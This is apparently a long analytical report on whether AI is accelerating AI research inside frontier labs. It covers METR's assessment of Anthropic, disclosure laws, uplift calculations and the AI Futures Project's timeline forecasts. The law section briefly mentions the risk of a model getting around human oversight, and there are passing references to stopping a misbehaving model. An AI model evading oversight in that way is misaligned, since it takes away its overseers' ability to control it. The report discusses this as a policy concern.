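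The findings are also nine months old, and METR expected the risk to grow substantially within months. It tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. Its later assessment of Anthropic went deeper but covered only one company, which removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

### What the law requires

METR took part in both exercises by agreement with the companies. Laws could in principle force a lab to disclose more, and four are especially relevant. The dates and deadlines for New York come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and those for the Illinois audits come from law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

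| Law | In force | Main duties of large developers | Gap for a hidden model |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, assess risks from internal use, report critical safety incidents within 15 days | The public doesn't see the reports on internal use |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | A model that causes no incident may attract no attention |
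| Illinois SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Duties similar to California's, plus a yearly independent audit | Audits don't start until 2028 |
| EU AI Act | In stages since 2024 | Notify the European Commission of the most powerful general-purpose models and manage their risks | Many duties depend on placing a model on the market |

California's law goes furthest on internal use. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and places its strictest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish frameworks explaining how they manage catastrophic risks from using models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also send the state's emergency services office a summary of their assessments of these risks, normally every three months.

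But the law covers catastrophic risk rather than how far ahead a lab is. It defines such a risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. A lab that judged a very capable model to be safe could comply without telling the public the model's name, its scores or the date it finished training. Developers must publish a report on a new model when they make it available to others, so a model kept inside the company doesn't need one. The state can learn more than the public because the summaries it receives are exempt from public records requests, but it still depends on what the developer chose to assess.

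California also protects employees who warn the authorities about catastrophic risks. This protection may do more to expose a hidden model than the reporting rules, since a worried researcher can describe something the company left out. It offers less help to an employee who only wants to reveal that the company's best model is a year ahead of its public ones.

Under the EU AI Act, the Commission presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting that threshold or learning that it will. That could alert regulators to a model before its release, but the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Its introductory text also suggests that a model used purely for internal processes may fall outside the rules if those processes aren't essential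 to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights.

Lawyers can argue about whether that describes a model a lab uses to build its next one. The lab could say that its research is internal, and a regulator could reply that the research is essential to the products the lab later sells. Pistillo's memorandum on internal deployment sets out arguments on both sides and leaves the question open.

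None of the four laws requires a developer to publish how far its best unreleased model is ahead of its best public one. Labs could easily add this figure to existing reports because they already score their models internally. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* makes the more ambitious proposal that developers share evidence about how much AI is speeding up their own progress, about internal incidents, and about whether they could stop a misbehaving model.

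### Attempts to compel disclosure

Investigators can demand information that reporting laws don't cover. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* describes subpoenas from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition regulator. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that on 26 October the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Subpoenas are legally binding, so the FTC can use them to get documents that a company would never volunteer. But this investigation is about consumer protection and safety incidents, and the FTC normally keeps what it collects confidential, so it could learn the size of any hidden lead without the public finding out.

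Members of Congress have had less success with letters, which companies can decline to answer. In the follow-up letter from Casar's office, House members called Anthropic's unwillingness to provide the requested information "deeply concerning". Mills (2026) reports in *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* that, after the Axios report, Senator Mark Kelly called for "independent examiners in these companies, now". Permanent examiners required by law would fix one weakness of METR's exercises, which is that a company can quietly withdraw from them.

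The dispute reached the British Parliament on 27 November, when Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the full version of METR's assessment. White (2026) refused on Anthropic's behalf on 4 December, calling the missing material commercially sensitive, but accepted that the redactions made it "hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day that commercial sensitivity was a reason not to publish the report, but no reason to keep it from a committee that would read it in confidence. He gave the company until 11 December to hand over a copy.

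## How much AI is speeding up AI research inside the labs

The assessment Byrne's committee has asked for is the most detailed outside measurement of how much AI is speeding up an AI company's own research. Forecasts of early superintelligence depend heavily on that speed-up, so even the redacted version has strongly influenced them.

Estimates of the speed-up run from 1.1 to 12 times, partly because people measure different things. Labour uplift is how many times faster researchers or engineers work with AI. Software progress is how fast they find methods that let a company train a better model on the same chips. Overall progress is how fast the models improve, which depends on the number of chips as well as the methods. A researcher who can write an experiment in an hour instead of a week may still wait a month for the chips to run it, so a large labour uplift can produce a much smaller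 gain in overall progress.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny reports that they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models for the work. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the team member's work. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that METR relied on records and interviews and didn't ask to try the unreleased models.

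Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. These tasks have a clear goal and a checkable result. METR said a speedup closer to 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. Some news coverage dropped these qualifications, and AP (2026) reported simply that Anthropic was developing its AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

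The main public evidence is that Anthropic's AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. The 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied its other assumptions, such as how the difficulty of the test tasks is distributed, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well, so the real uncertainty is wider than the interval, especially at the lower end.

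The estimate of 1.4, which includes other developers' models, is also hard to interpret. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case some of the acceleration isn't real, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Brinsa raises the related concern that Anthropic had a fairly slow stretch before late 2025, so almost any later pace would look fast by comparison.

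However, the estimate has risen as more models have been included. Mowshowitz recalls that the speed-up was 1.5 or more in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, about 1.7 in a card for a Claude Haiku model, and 1.9 in METR's estimate, which includes newer internal models. The three estimates share most of their data and so aren't independent, but if there had been a single jump at Mythos Preview, the estimate would have fallen as ordinary models followed it. The result also surprised some experts, including Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

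A faster pace doesn't show that AI is the cause. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. It thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher at Anthropic named hiring as probably the biggest. For October 2026, METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. On that guess, AI alone would have raised the pace to

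1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72

times the old one. METR called the 80% substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's own staff did not agree on a figure. The interviews at least suggest how AI could have this effect. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to write, and that with AI they now tried many more ideas.

Readers can't check the 80%, because Anthropic redacted the estimates of algorithmic progress, several intermediate measures, and the details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The full text might not settle the matter either, since METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and wrote that AI was speeding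 up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much".

Midway through the exercise, Anthropic also dropped METR's planned check of how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe. METR had not reached a conclusion by then.

### Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration"

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties its safety measures to what its models can do, sets a threshold for this kind of speed-up. According to Cotra's summary of the version in force since July 2026, a model meets the threshold only when Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research. The automation of research, rather than extra computing power or some other input, must also plausibly explain the difference.

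In early November, Anthropic warned in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks the company already has. Both positions are defensible. METR found a pace of about twice the average since March 2024, but the policy uses the fastest sustained rate as its baseline. If that average includes a slow stretch, Anthropic is further from the threshold than METR's comparison suggests.

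Anthropic had been close to a twofold speed-up for months. In August it published a risk report that described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. According to Brinsa, the private version of the report had a central estimate just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but wrote that a speed-up above 2 was plausible. Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the company's models of 15 July had already crossed an early-warning threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

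The rule takes effect at exactly 2, but reasonable methods give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Nobody can measure the quantity precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2.03, so in practice Anthropic decides when it has met the threshold.

### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

If AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra works out how much more in three steps.

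She first converts overall progress into software progress. She treats a model's ability as depending on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gains from better methods. Suppose that training compute normally triples each year and better methods triple what a lab gets out of it. Effective compute then grows by a factor of 9 each year. Doubling the pace would fit two years of growth into one, for a factor of 81. Training compute still supplies only a factor of 3, so better methods must supply a factor of 27, which is normally three years of software progress.

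More generally, if software supplies a fraction f of normal progress, and overall progress speeds up by a factor S, then

software speed-up = 1 + (S − 1) / f.

With S = 2, the answer is 3 if software supplies half of normal progress and 2.5 if it supplies two thirds. Cotra gives the same range, then widens it to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain. This step assumes that AECI scores rise in proportion to the growth of effective compute, and that training compute has kept to its old trend. METR's finding supports the second assumption.

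The next step goes from software progress to labour. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so Cotra uses a Cobb–Douglas function, a standard formula in economics for output that depends on more than one input:

software progress = labour^0.5 × experiment compute^0.5.

The equal exponents mean that labour and experiment compute matter equally. If experiment compute stays on trend, doubling the speed of software progress takes 2² = 4 times the labour, and tripling it takes 3² = 9 times. Cotra's first estimate of the labour uplift is therefore 4 to 9 times.

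Finally, Cotra allows for ideas getting harder to find. A lab that makes discoveries faster also uses up the easy ones faster. Normally, hiring and new chips roughly make up for this. After months of faster progress they no longer do, and the uplift has to keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra puts the required uplift at perhaps 10 today. For a lab that needs software progress 2.5 times as fast, it starts at 2.5² = 6.25 and reaches 10 once each advance has become about 26% harder than it would have been on the old trend. She stresses that the true figure could be well above or below 10.

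Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to a researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside. This is a bigger gain than replacing each researcher with a team of ten. Ten people have to divide up the work and keep one another informed, so in an hour they do much less than ten times as much as one person. She doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same effect by hiring any number of people.

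### What staff surveys and code output show

Cotra finds it striking that her figure of 10 is so close to the 12-fold speed-up that Anthropic's employees reported in October. But the employees' figure comes from informal Slack polls in which they voted with emoji. METR called the polls very loose evidence.

METR had already criticised a more formal survey of Anthropic employees, which the company used in its February 2026 risk report to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 was nowhere near automating research. METR (2026) objected that the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, the questions were poorly framed, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of evidence that had come out since. A bad survey can understate how much AI is contributing to research as well as overstate it.

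People are also bad at judging their own speed. In a trial in early 2025, METR randomly assigned programming tasks to be done with or without AI. The programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had slowed them by about 20%. The trial shows that feeling faster is weak evidence of being faster. It doesn't show that AI slows down Anthropic's staff today, because they have far better models and far more experience using them.

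AI can also increase the speed of work more than its value. For example, someone might use AI to make a chart in ten minutes that would once have taken a day, but that they would never have bothered to make. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI but put the increase in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times. When asked the same question about different dates, respondents put the increase in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times for March 2027.

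Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to avoid self-reports by starting from code. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged 8 times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time on coding, and AI helps with nothing else, a Cobb–Douglas function gives a labour uplift of

8^0.5 = 2.83.

Kwa's estimate stays between 2.75 and 2.91 across a wide range of assumptions about how easily coding and the rest of the job can substitute for each other. The eightfold increase in code rules out the most pessimistic assumption, that researchers need code and everything else in fixed proportions. In that case, even instant coding could only double the amount of code, because the other half of the job would take as long as before.

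However, a line of code from an AI may be worth less than one from a person. If AI helps more with unimportant code than with important code, Kwa's estimate falls to between 2.33 and 2.66. In METR's trial, programmers also wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. Correcting for this as well lowers the estimate to about 1.8 to 2.1. But even a 1.3-fold speed-up in work other than coding would raise the simple estimate from 2.83 to 3.22. Kwa settles on about 2.5, and notes that some colleagues at METR disagree.

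That is a quarter of Cotra's figure, but the two calculations are closer than they first appear, because this one describes the second quarter of 2026. In polls, the staff's own estimate rose from about 5 in June to 12 in October. If the true uplift grew in the same proportion, Kwa's 2.5 would have become 6, which is within Cotra's initial range. The polls are weak evidence even as a measure of growth, because staff may have meant something different in October than in June.

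### The case for a smaller uplift

Tadepalli at first accepted the argument for a very large uplift and published an explainer supporting METR's findings. By late November he had changed his mind, for reasons involving computing power and what a large uplift would imply.

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, the computing power a lab uses for final training runs, but not in experiment compute, which researchers use to test ideas. Tadepalli thinks faster growth in experiment compute is extremely likely, because more productive researchers get more out of each extra chip, so a sensible company gives them more chips. Using a model by Greenblatt, he calculates that doubling experiment compute relative to its trend would by itself speed up overall progress by a factor of 1.24.

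In Cotra's formula, doubling experiment compute halves the labour uplift needed to explain any given speed-up. The table applies her method to three of METR's estimates, on the assumption that software accounts for two thirds of normal progress and without her allowance for ideas getting harder to find.

| Speed-up of overall progress | Labour uplift needed if experiment compute is on trend | Labour uplift needed if experiment compute is at twice its trend |
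|---|---|---|
| 1.4 (all developers' models) | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 1.9 (METR's main estimate) | 5.5 | 2.8 |
| 2.8 (top of the 95% interval) | 13.7 | 6.8 |

The required uplift varies about tenfold across the table, even though every entry is consistent with something METR published. Squaring the software speed-up magnifies any error in the original measurement, so the calculation can show only that the evidence is compatible with Anthropic's researchers working ten times faster.

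Tadepalli's other main objection is that people inside the company would find the implications of a large uplift absurd. He takes the sevenfold uplift he had earlier used to explain METR's result. In Greenblatt's model, labour has an exponent of 0.55 and experiment compute has one of 0.45, so making labour 7 times faster multiplies software progress by 7^0.55, or about 2.9. To get the same gain from experiment compute alone, Anthropic would need nearly 11 times as much. It should therefore be willing to give up about 91% of its experiment compute rather than lose its AI.

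The trade-off for staff is more extreme. If matching a sevenfold increase in everyone's speed would take 49 times as many people, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing that speedup. Tadepalli suspects that the researchers themselves would reject both trades. He also suspects that the wording of the polls affected the answers, since people may readily say they are 12 times as productive but would hesitate to say they are 1,100% more productive.

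OpenAI asked its researchers about trades of this kind. As Tadepalli reports, the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its people, to use the best current AI instead of GPT-5.2, a model from late 2025. Working backwards with the same formulas gives

(1 / 0.7)^(0.45 / 0.55) ≈ 1.34 for computing power, and

(1 / 0.6)^0.5 ≈ 1.29 for people.

The answers to the two questions nearly agree, which is reassuring because the questions are quite different. An uplift of about 1.3 would make overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast. Tadepalli expects the true uplift to be slightly higher.

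These objections have answers, some better than others. The OpenAI question compares new models with GPT-5.2 rather than with no AI, so it omits GPT-5.2's own contribution. If that model made researchers 1.5 times as productive, they would now be about twice as productive as with no AI. The survey was also of OpenAI's staff, and Anthropic's staff may get more out of their models. The formula was never meant for extremes like the trade involving 98% of the researchers. A company left with 2% of its researchers would have nobody to work on many of its projects, so its staff could reasonably refuse the trade even if AI did make them seven times faster.

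The point about experiment compute is stronger. Tadepalli (2026) developed it a week later in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, arguing that a lab whose researchers become K times as productive should give them K times the computing power for experiments. In Greenblatt's model, software progress then rises by a factor of K^0.55 × K^0.45, and AI deserves 55% of the credit. Applying this split to the 80% of the acceleration that METR attributes to AI gives 44% to AI and 36% to experiment compute.

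How much experiment compute a lab adds depends on what the chips cost it. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), a summary written by an AI model, reports that Tadepalli concedes a weakness in his calculation, which assumes that each extra chip costs Anthropic the same as the last. But the company has to buy chips or divert them from training and paying customers, and both get more expensive as it needs more. For AI to account for 80% of the acceleration in his model, a tenfold labour uplift would have to come with only about twice the usual experiment compute. Tadepalli finds it hard to believe that Anthropic would have added so little compute after a full year.

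Part of this disagreement is about what "due to AI" means. If Anthropic gave its researchers more chips because AI had made them more productive, then without AI it would have lost both the extra labour and much of the reason for the extra chips. The 80% figure and Tadepalli's 44% could then both be right. His figure matters more for predicting what comes next, since a lab can run a better model as soon as it has one but still has to obtain more chips. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. METR's supporting details on bottlenecks are redacted.

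Greenblatt's own view is another reason for caution about the largest figures. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that an uplift of 4 would mean Anthropic was indifferent between keeping its AI and having every technical employee do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in each hour without AI. Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that Mythos Preview was worth that much, and wrote that he would radically shorten his forecasts if he came to believe it.

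### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind report

OpenAI has published two accounts of its own research. The first, *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), announced that the company had met its goal of building an automated "research intern" by that month. By this OpenAI means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue. The company's next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

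The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that before June, OpenAI's agents ran for fewer hours than its research staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. The heaviest users, the top tenth of the research organisation, each used more than $7,000 worth of tokens a day. Researchers who ran experiments were running more of them than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. They also asked one another for help less often, and one team stopped holding office hours.

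These numbers measure how much the agents run, which is weak evidence of how much useful work they produce. High-level planning was still a tiny part of the agents' output. More than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed a person to step in at least once. OpenAI expected the overall pace of progress to lag behind these measures.

In November the company published a second account, subtitled "The jagged frontier", which included the survey that Tadepalli used. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures what goes into research, how researchers work and what comes out, and describes the agents' performance as uneven. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares OpenAI's data on real tasks with the time horizons extrapolated from METR's tests. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed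 in its own work, and for Google the ratio was 41.

Ratios that large are a strong reason not to treat a time horizon as the length of job that an employee can safely hand over. Real tasks are messier than test tasks, with unclear instructions and systems that only colleagues understand. AI could still be speeding up research despite these ratios. An agent that needs help every hour can save its supervisor most of a week, and the horizon observed at work depends partly on which tasks staff choose to delegate.

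Google DeepMind reached the most sceptical conclusion. The safety report for its October model, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development. It also found that AI is automating some parts of the work while people remain involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) adds that the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above that trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

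One of the lab's leaders gave a different impression a few weeks later. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. He may have been thinking of Gemini 4 Carbon and Neon, which came out after the October report, or he may have been using the term for any help AI gives in building its successors. The October finding is better evidence because it is based on measurements, but it may already be out of date.

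Anthropic and Google DeepMind could both be right about themselves. Anthropic may have reorganised its research around AI agents sooner, or its slow stretch before late 2025 may make its acceleration look larger. But it would be surprising if AI had doubled the pace of research at one company and had no measurable effect at another with similar models and plenty of chips, especially since DeepMind returned to the front in the autumn. The true effect is therefore probably below the headline figure of 2 at Anthropic and above zero at Google DeepMind.

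### Tasks that require judgement

Most of these measurements favour work that a computer can check. On 20 November METR published a broader test of public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It extended METR's time-horizon tests with much longer tasks and some that have no single right answer. METR reports that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

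The models kept improving along the same exponential trend on tasks whose results can be checked, but they did much worse on tasks that required judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, describes two tests of judgement. In one, the models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. In the other, the models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new tests and was not surprised by the results. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can score each attempt, but no program can score a choice of research direction, which may take months to prove right or wrong.

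The labour uplift is limited by the parts of a researcher's job that AI doesn't speed up. Suppose a researcher spends a tenth of their time on judgement, meaning deciding what to try and what the results mean. If AI gives no help with this and the rest of the job can't substitute for it, the uplift can't exceed 10, even if AI does everything else instantly. If judgement takes a quarter of the time, the limit is 4. In practice, an uplift as large as Cotra's would require AI to speed up judgement too, or to make it less necessary.

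The second possibility is realistic. A researcher who can't tell which of ten ideas is best can have agents write experiments for all ten by the afternoon. Each experiment needs chips, so a lab that replaces judgement with trial and error will use much more compute for experiments. Tadepalli suspects Anthropic has been doing this.

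## How the AI Futures Project calculates its dates

If AI is already speeding up AI research, every later milestone will arrive sooner. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting non-profit that defined the Automated Coder (AC) and Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) milestones, has published the most detailed calculations of how much sooner. In August 2026 its most bullish forecaster, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave a 50% chance of a SAR before 2029. By 10 November, after METR's assessment of Anthropic, all of the project's forecasters thought a SAR would probably arrive in 2027. Both milestones depend on what a lab would do with the AI it has, so the first SAR would count even if nobody outside the company could use it.

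### The AI 2027 scenario

The project became well known in April 2025, when Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published *AI 2027* with Alexander and other colleagues. *AI 2027* is a story about a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose rivals are three to nine months behind. It draws on existing trends, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

In the story, the public AI agents of mid-2025 are unreliable assistants for tasks such as ordering a burrito, while specialised agents are starting to change programming and research with little public attention. OpenBrain then builds the world's largest data centres for a model called Agent-1, whose training takes 4 × 10^27 operations, 200 times the scenario's figure for GPT-4. Agent-1 speeds up the research that produces Agent-2, and each later model speeds up work on the next. In 2027 the company automates first its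 coding and then its research, and has a superintelligence around the end of the year.

This chain of events depends mainly on unreleased models. In the scenario, OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 for its own research and releases only a smaller version of Agent-3, months after the full model has begun writing the company's code. Because the internal models keep making research faster, a delay of a few months means an ever larger gap in ability between internal and public models. The same delay wouldn't matter much at an ordinary pace of progress.

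In a note added that November, the authors explained that 2027 had been their most likely year at the time of publication, and that their medians were somewhat later. Many readers had taken the title as a prediction that superintelligence would arrive in 2027. A forecaster's most likely year can be earlier than their median. If a forecaster gives 25% to 2027, 20% to 2028, 15% to 2029 and the remaining 40% to later years, the most likely single year is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the cumulative probability first passes 50%.

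The forecasts behind the scenario used a stricter coding milestone than AC. The AI Futures Project's *Takeoff Forecast* defines a "superhuman coder" as a system for which 5% of a company's computing budget is enough to run 30 agents per researcher, each completing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's top coder. A company with 1,000 researchers would then have the coding capacity of 900,000 copies of its top coder. The project's *Timelines Forecast* estimated when such a system would arrive, partly by extending the trend in time horizons. With typical settings, its model gave dates in 2027 or 2028. Eli Lifland, another author, had a personal median of 2030 because he suspected that the model contained mistakes.

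### Setting the threshold for an Automated Coder

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced those calculations in December 2025. It is based on effective compute, which grows with training compute and with software efficiency, the project's term for the gains from better methods. The forecasters run the model many times with different input values and take their probabilities from the spread of results. They have data for some inputs and rely on intuition for the rest.

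The model first estimates how much effective compute an AC would need. Originally the forecasters extended METR's trend in time horizons and guessed the horizon at which AI could replace a lab's whole coding staff, which nobody knows. Kokotajlo estimated three years of skilled work at an 80% success rate, then cut that to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much. The forecasters also expect horizons to grow faster than exponentially at some point, because an AI that could outperform people at tasks of any length would have an infinite horizon. Experts disagree strongly about when that faster growth would begin, and the forecast date for an AC depends heavily on it.

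In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead added two alternatives in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. One is coding uplift, or how many times faster a lab's software engineers work with AI. The other is the leading AI company's revenue, which had grown about tenfold for every 15-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The forecasters guess how much revenue a company would have when it first had an AC, then estimate when models would be good enough to earn that much. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on prices and on how many chips a company reserves for customers. The forecasters give coding uplift the most weight because it is clearer what level of uplift would correspond to an AC.

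### A worked example with coding uplift

An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so the forecasters track uplift minus 1, the part that AI adds. They assume this quantity doubles at a fixed rate. If the uplift today is u, the uplift needed for an AC is U, and the doubling time is d months, the wait is

t = d × log₂[(U − 1) / (u − 1)].

In August, Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20, and a doubling time of 5 months for uplift minus 1. Growing from 1 to 19 takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, which puts an AC in May 2028.

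The present uplift is very uncertain. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, but METR thought these figures were too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. In an April survey, the typical answer from Anthropic's staff was 4. The table shows the date for each starting value, first with Kokotajlo's doubling time and then with a shorter one. The Anthropic surveys imply the shorter time after a correction for Mythos Preview's unusually high ability.

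| Coding uplift in August 2026 | AC if uplift minus 1 doubles every 5 months | AC if it doubles every 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | April 2030 | March 2029 |
| 1.2 | May 2029 | July 2028 |
| 1.5 | October 2028 | February 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | November 2027 |
| 4 | September 2027 | May 2027 |

If uplift minus 1 starts half as high, the date moves back by one doubling time, whatever the starting value. Uplift minus 1 is 75 times as large for the highest starting value in the table as for the lowest, but with a five-month doubling time their dates are only 31 months apart. Raising the threshold from 20 to 32, the full model's median, adds only three and a half months.

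The calculation works even if staff misreport their uplift, as long as their errors stay the same. If people always report three times the true value of uplift minus 1, a reported uplift of 4 means a true uplift of 2, but the doubling time is still correct. The method goes wrong if the exaggeration grows, for example because staff become more enthusiastic about AI or start using it for work they would otherwise have skipped.

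In the full model, the doubling time shrinks as AI automates more coding tasks and speeds up progress. The forecasters also adjust the results using their own judgement. Kokotajlo's overall median in August was November 2027, half a year earlier than the date from the simple calculation.

### Research taste and the feedback loop

Automating all of a lab's coding wouldn't supply the judgement that research needs. The AI Futures Project calls skill at this "research taste". In the model, a median researcher has a taste of 1, and one of the very best, about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, has a taste of around 4. With the same number of experiments, the top researcher therefore makes four times as much progress. Taste grows exponentially with skill, so someone z standard deviations above the median has a taste of roughly

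4^(z / 3.1).

A researcher one standard deviation above the median has about 1.6 times the median research taste, and a researcher two above has about 2.4 times. Data on human researchers give at least some guide to these numbers. By the same formula, an AI nine standard deviations above the median would have 56 times the median taste, but nobody knows whether research ideas can be that much better.

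The model links coding, taste and computing power in a loop:

1. AI and human engineers write the code for experiments. Adding more of them has diminishing returns, so four times as much coding labour only doubles the effective speed.
2. Coding speed and experiment compute together determine how many experiments the lab can run. A shortage of either holds back the other.
3. Experiments multiplied by research taste give the lab's total research effort.
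4. Research effort raises software efficiency, although each further gain is harder to find.
5. Higher software efficiency raises effective compute, which makes the next AI better at both coding and taste.

Steps 4 and 5 determine whether the loop speeds up. If S is software efficiency and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, then

growth rate of S = research effort / S^β.

With β equal to 1, a lab that doubles its software efficiency needs twice the research effort to keep improving at the same rate. More coding labour helps less and less, because the lab can't run more experiments than its chips allow. Better research taste helps even with the same chips, so it becomes the main source of acceleration once AI has automated coding.

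AI's research taste has little effect on the lab at first, because AI replaces only the researchers with the poorest taste, which barely changes the average. The effect grows much larger as AI overtakes most of the staff. AI becomes a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) when its taste matches that of the top human researcher, and after that humans no longer limit the loop. The forecasters define an ASI as an AI that is ahead of the best humans by twice as much as they are ahead of the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. They describe their conversion from research ability to general ability as very rough. Whether a SAR would lead quickly to superintelligence is a separate dispute.

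### How the forecasts changed

| Update | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | AC in late 2029 | AC in 2032 | New model, with less help from AI before it fully automates coding |
| April 2026 | AC in mid-2028 | AC in mid-2030 | Time horizons doubling faster than expected |
| August 2026 | AC in November 2027 | AC in January 2030 | Coding uplift and revenue added as thresholds |
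| 10 November 2026 | SAR probably in 2027 | SAR probably in 2027 | METR's assessment of Anthropic |

The December model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the previous model had. Most of the change came from better modelling, mainly a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all of the coding, rather than from new evidence. For his own forecast, Lifland moved the model's date from late 2030 to mid-2032 to allow for unknown mistakes and a possible shortage of training data. He gave a 10% chance that coding would be fully automated by mid-2027 and a 10% chance that it would take until 2085 or later.

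In April the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reversed part of that delay. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Over ten doublings, Kokotajlo's change shortens the forecast by 15 months. Reducing his threshold from three years of work to one removes only about 1.6 doublings, or just over six months, if growth is simply exponential. The forecasters' dates for Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, moved about a year and a half earlier.

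The August update changed the dates less. Kokotajlo was struck that time horizons, coding uplift and revenue all gave him nearly the same answer, and he became more confident. The three methods use different data, but he chose the uncertain inputs for all of them. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that its authors may have unconsciously picked values that confirmed their existing views, though they tried not to look at the results first. Brendan Halstead gave his own forecast for the first time, with a median of January 2029.

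Even at that point, the project's three forecasters gave wide ranges. All three gave at least a 10% chance of an AC by mid-2027. Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance of one by April 2030, Halstead by 2050 and Lifland by 2070.

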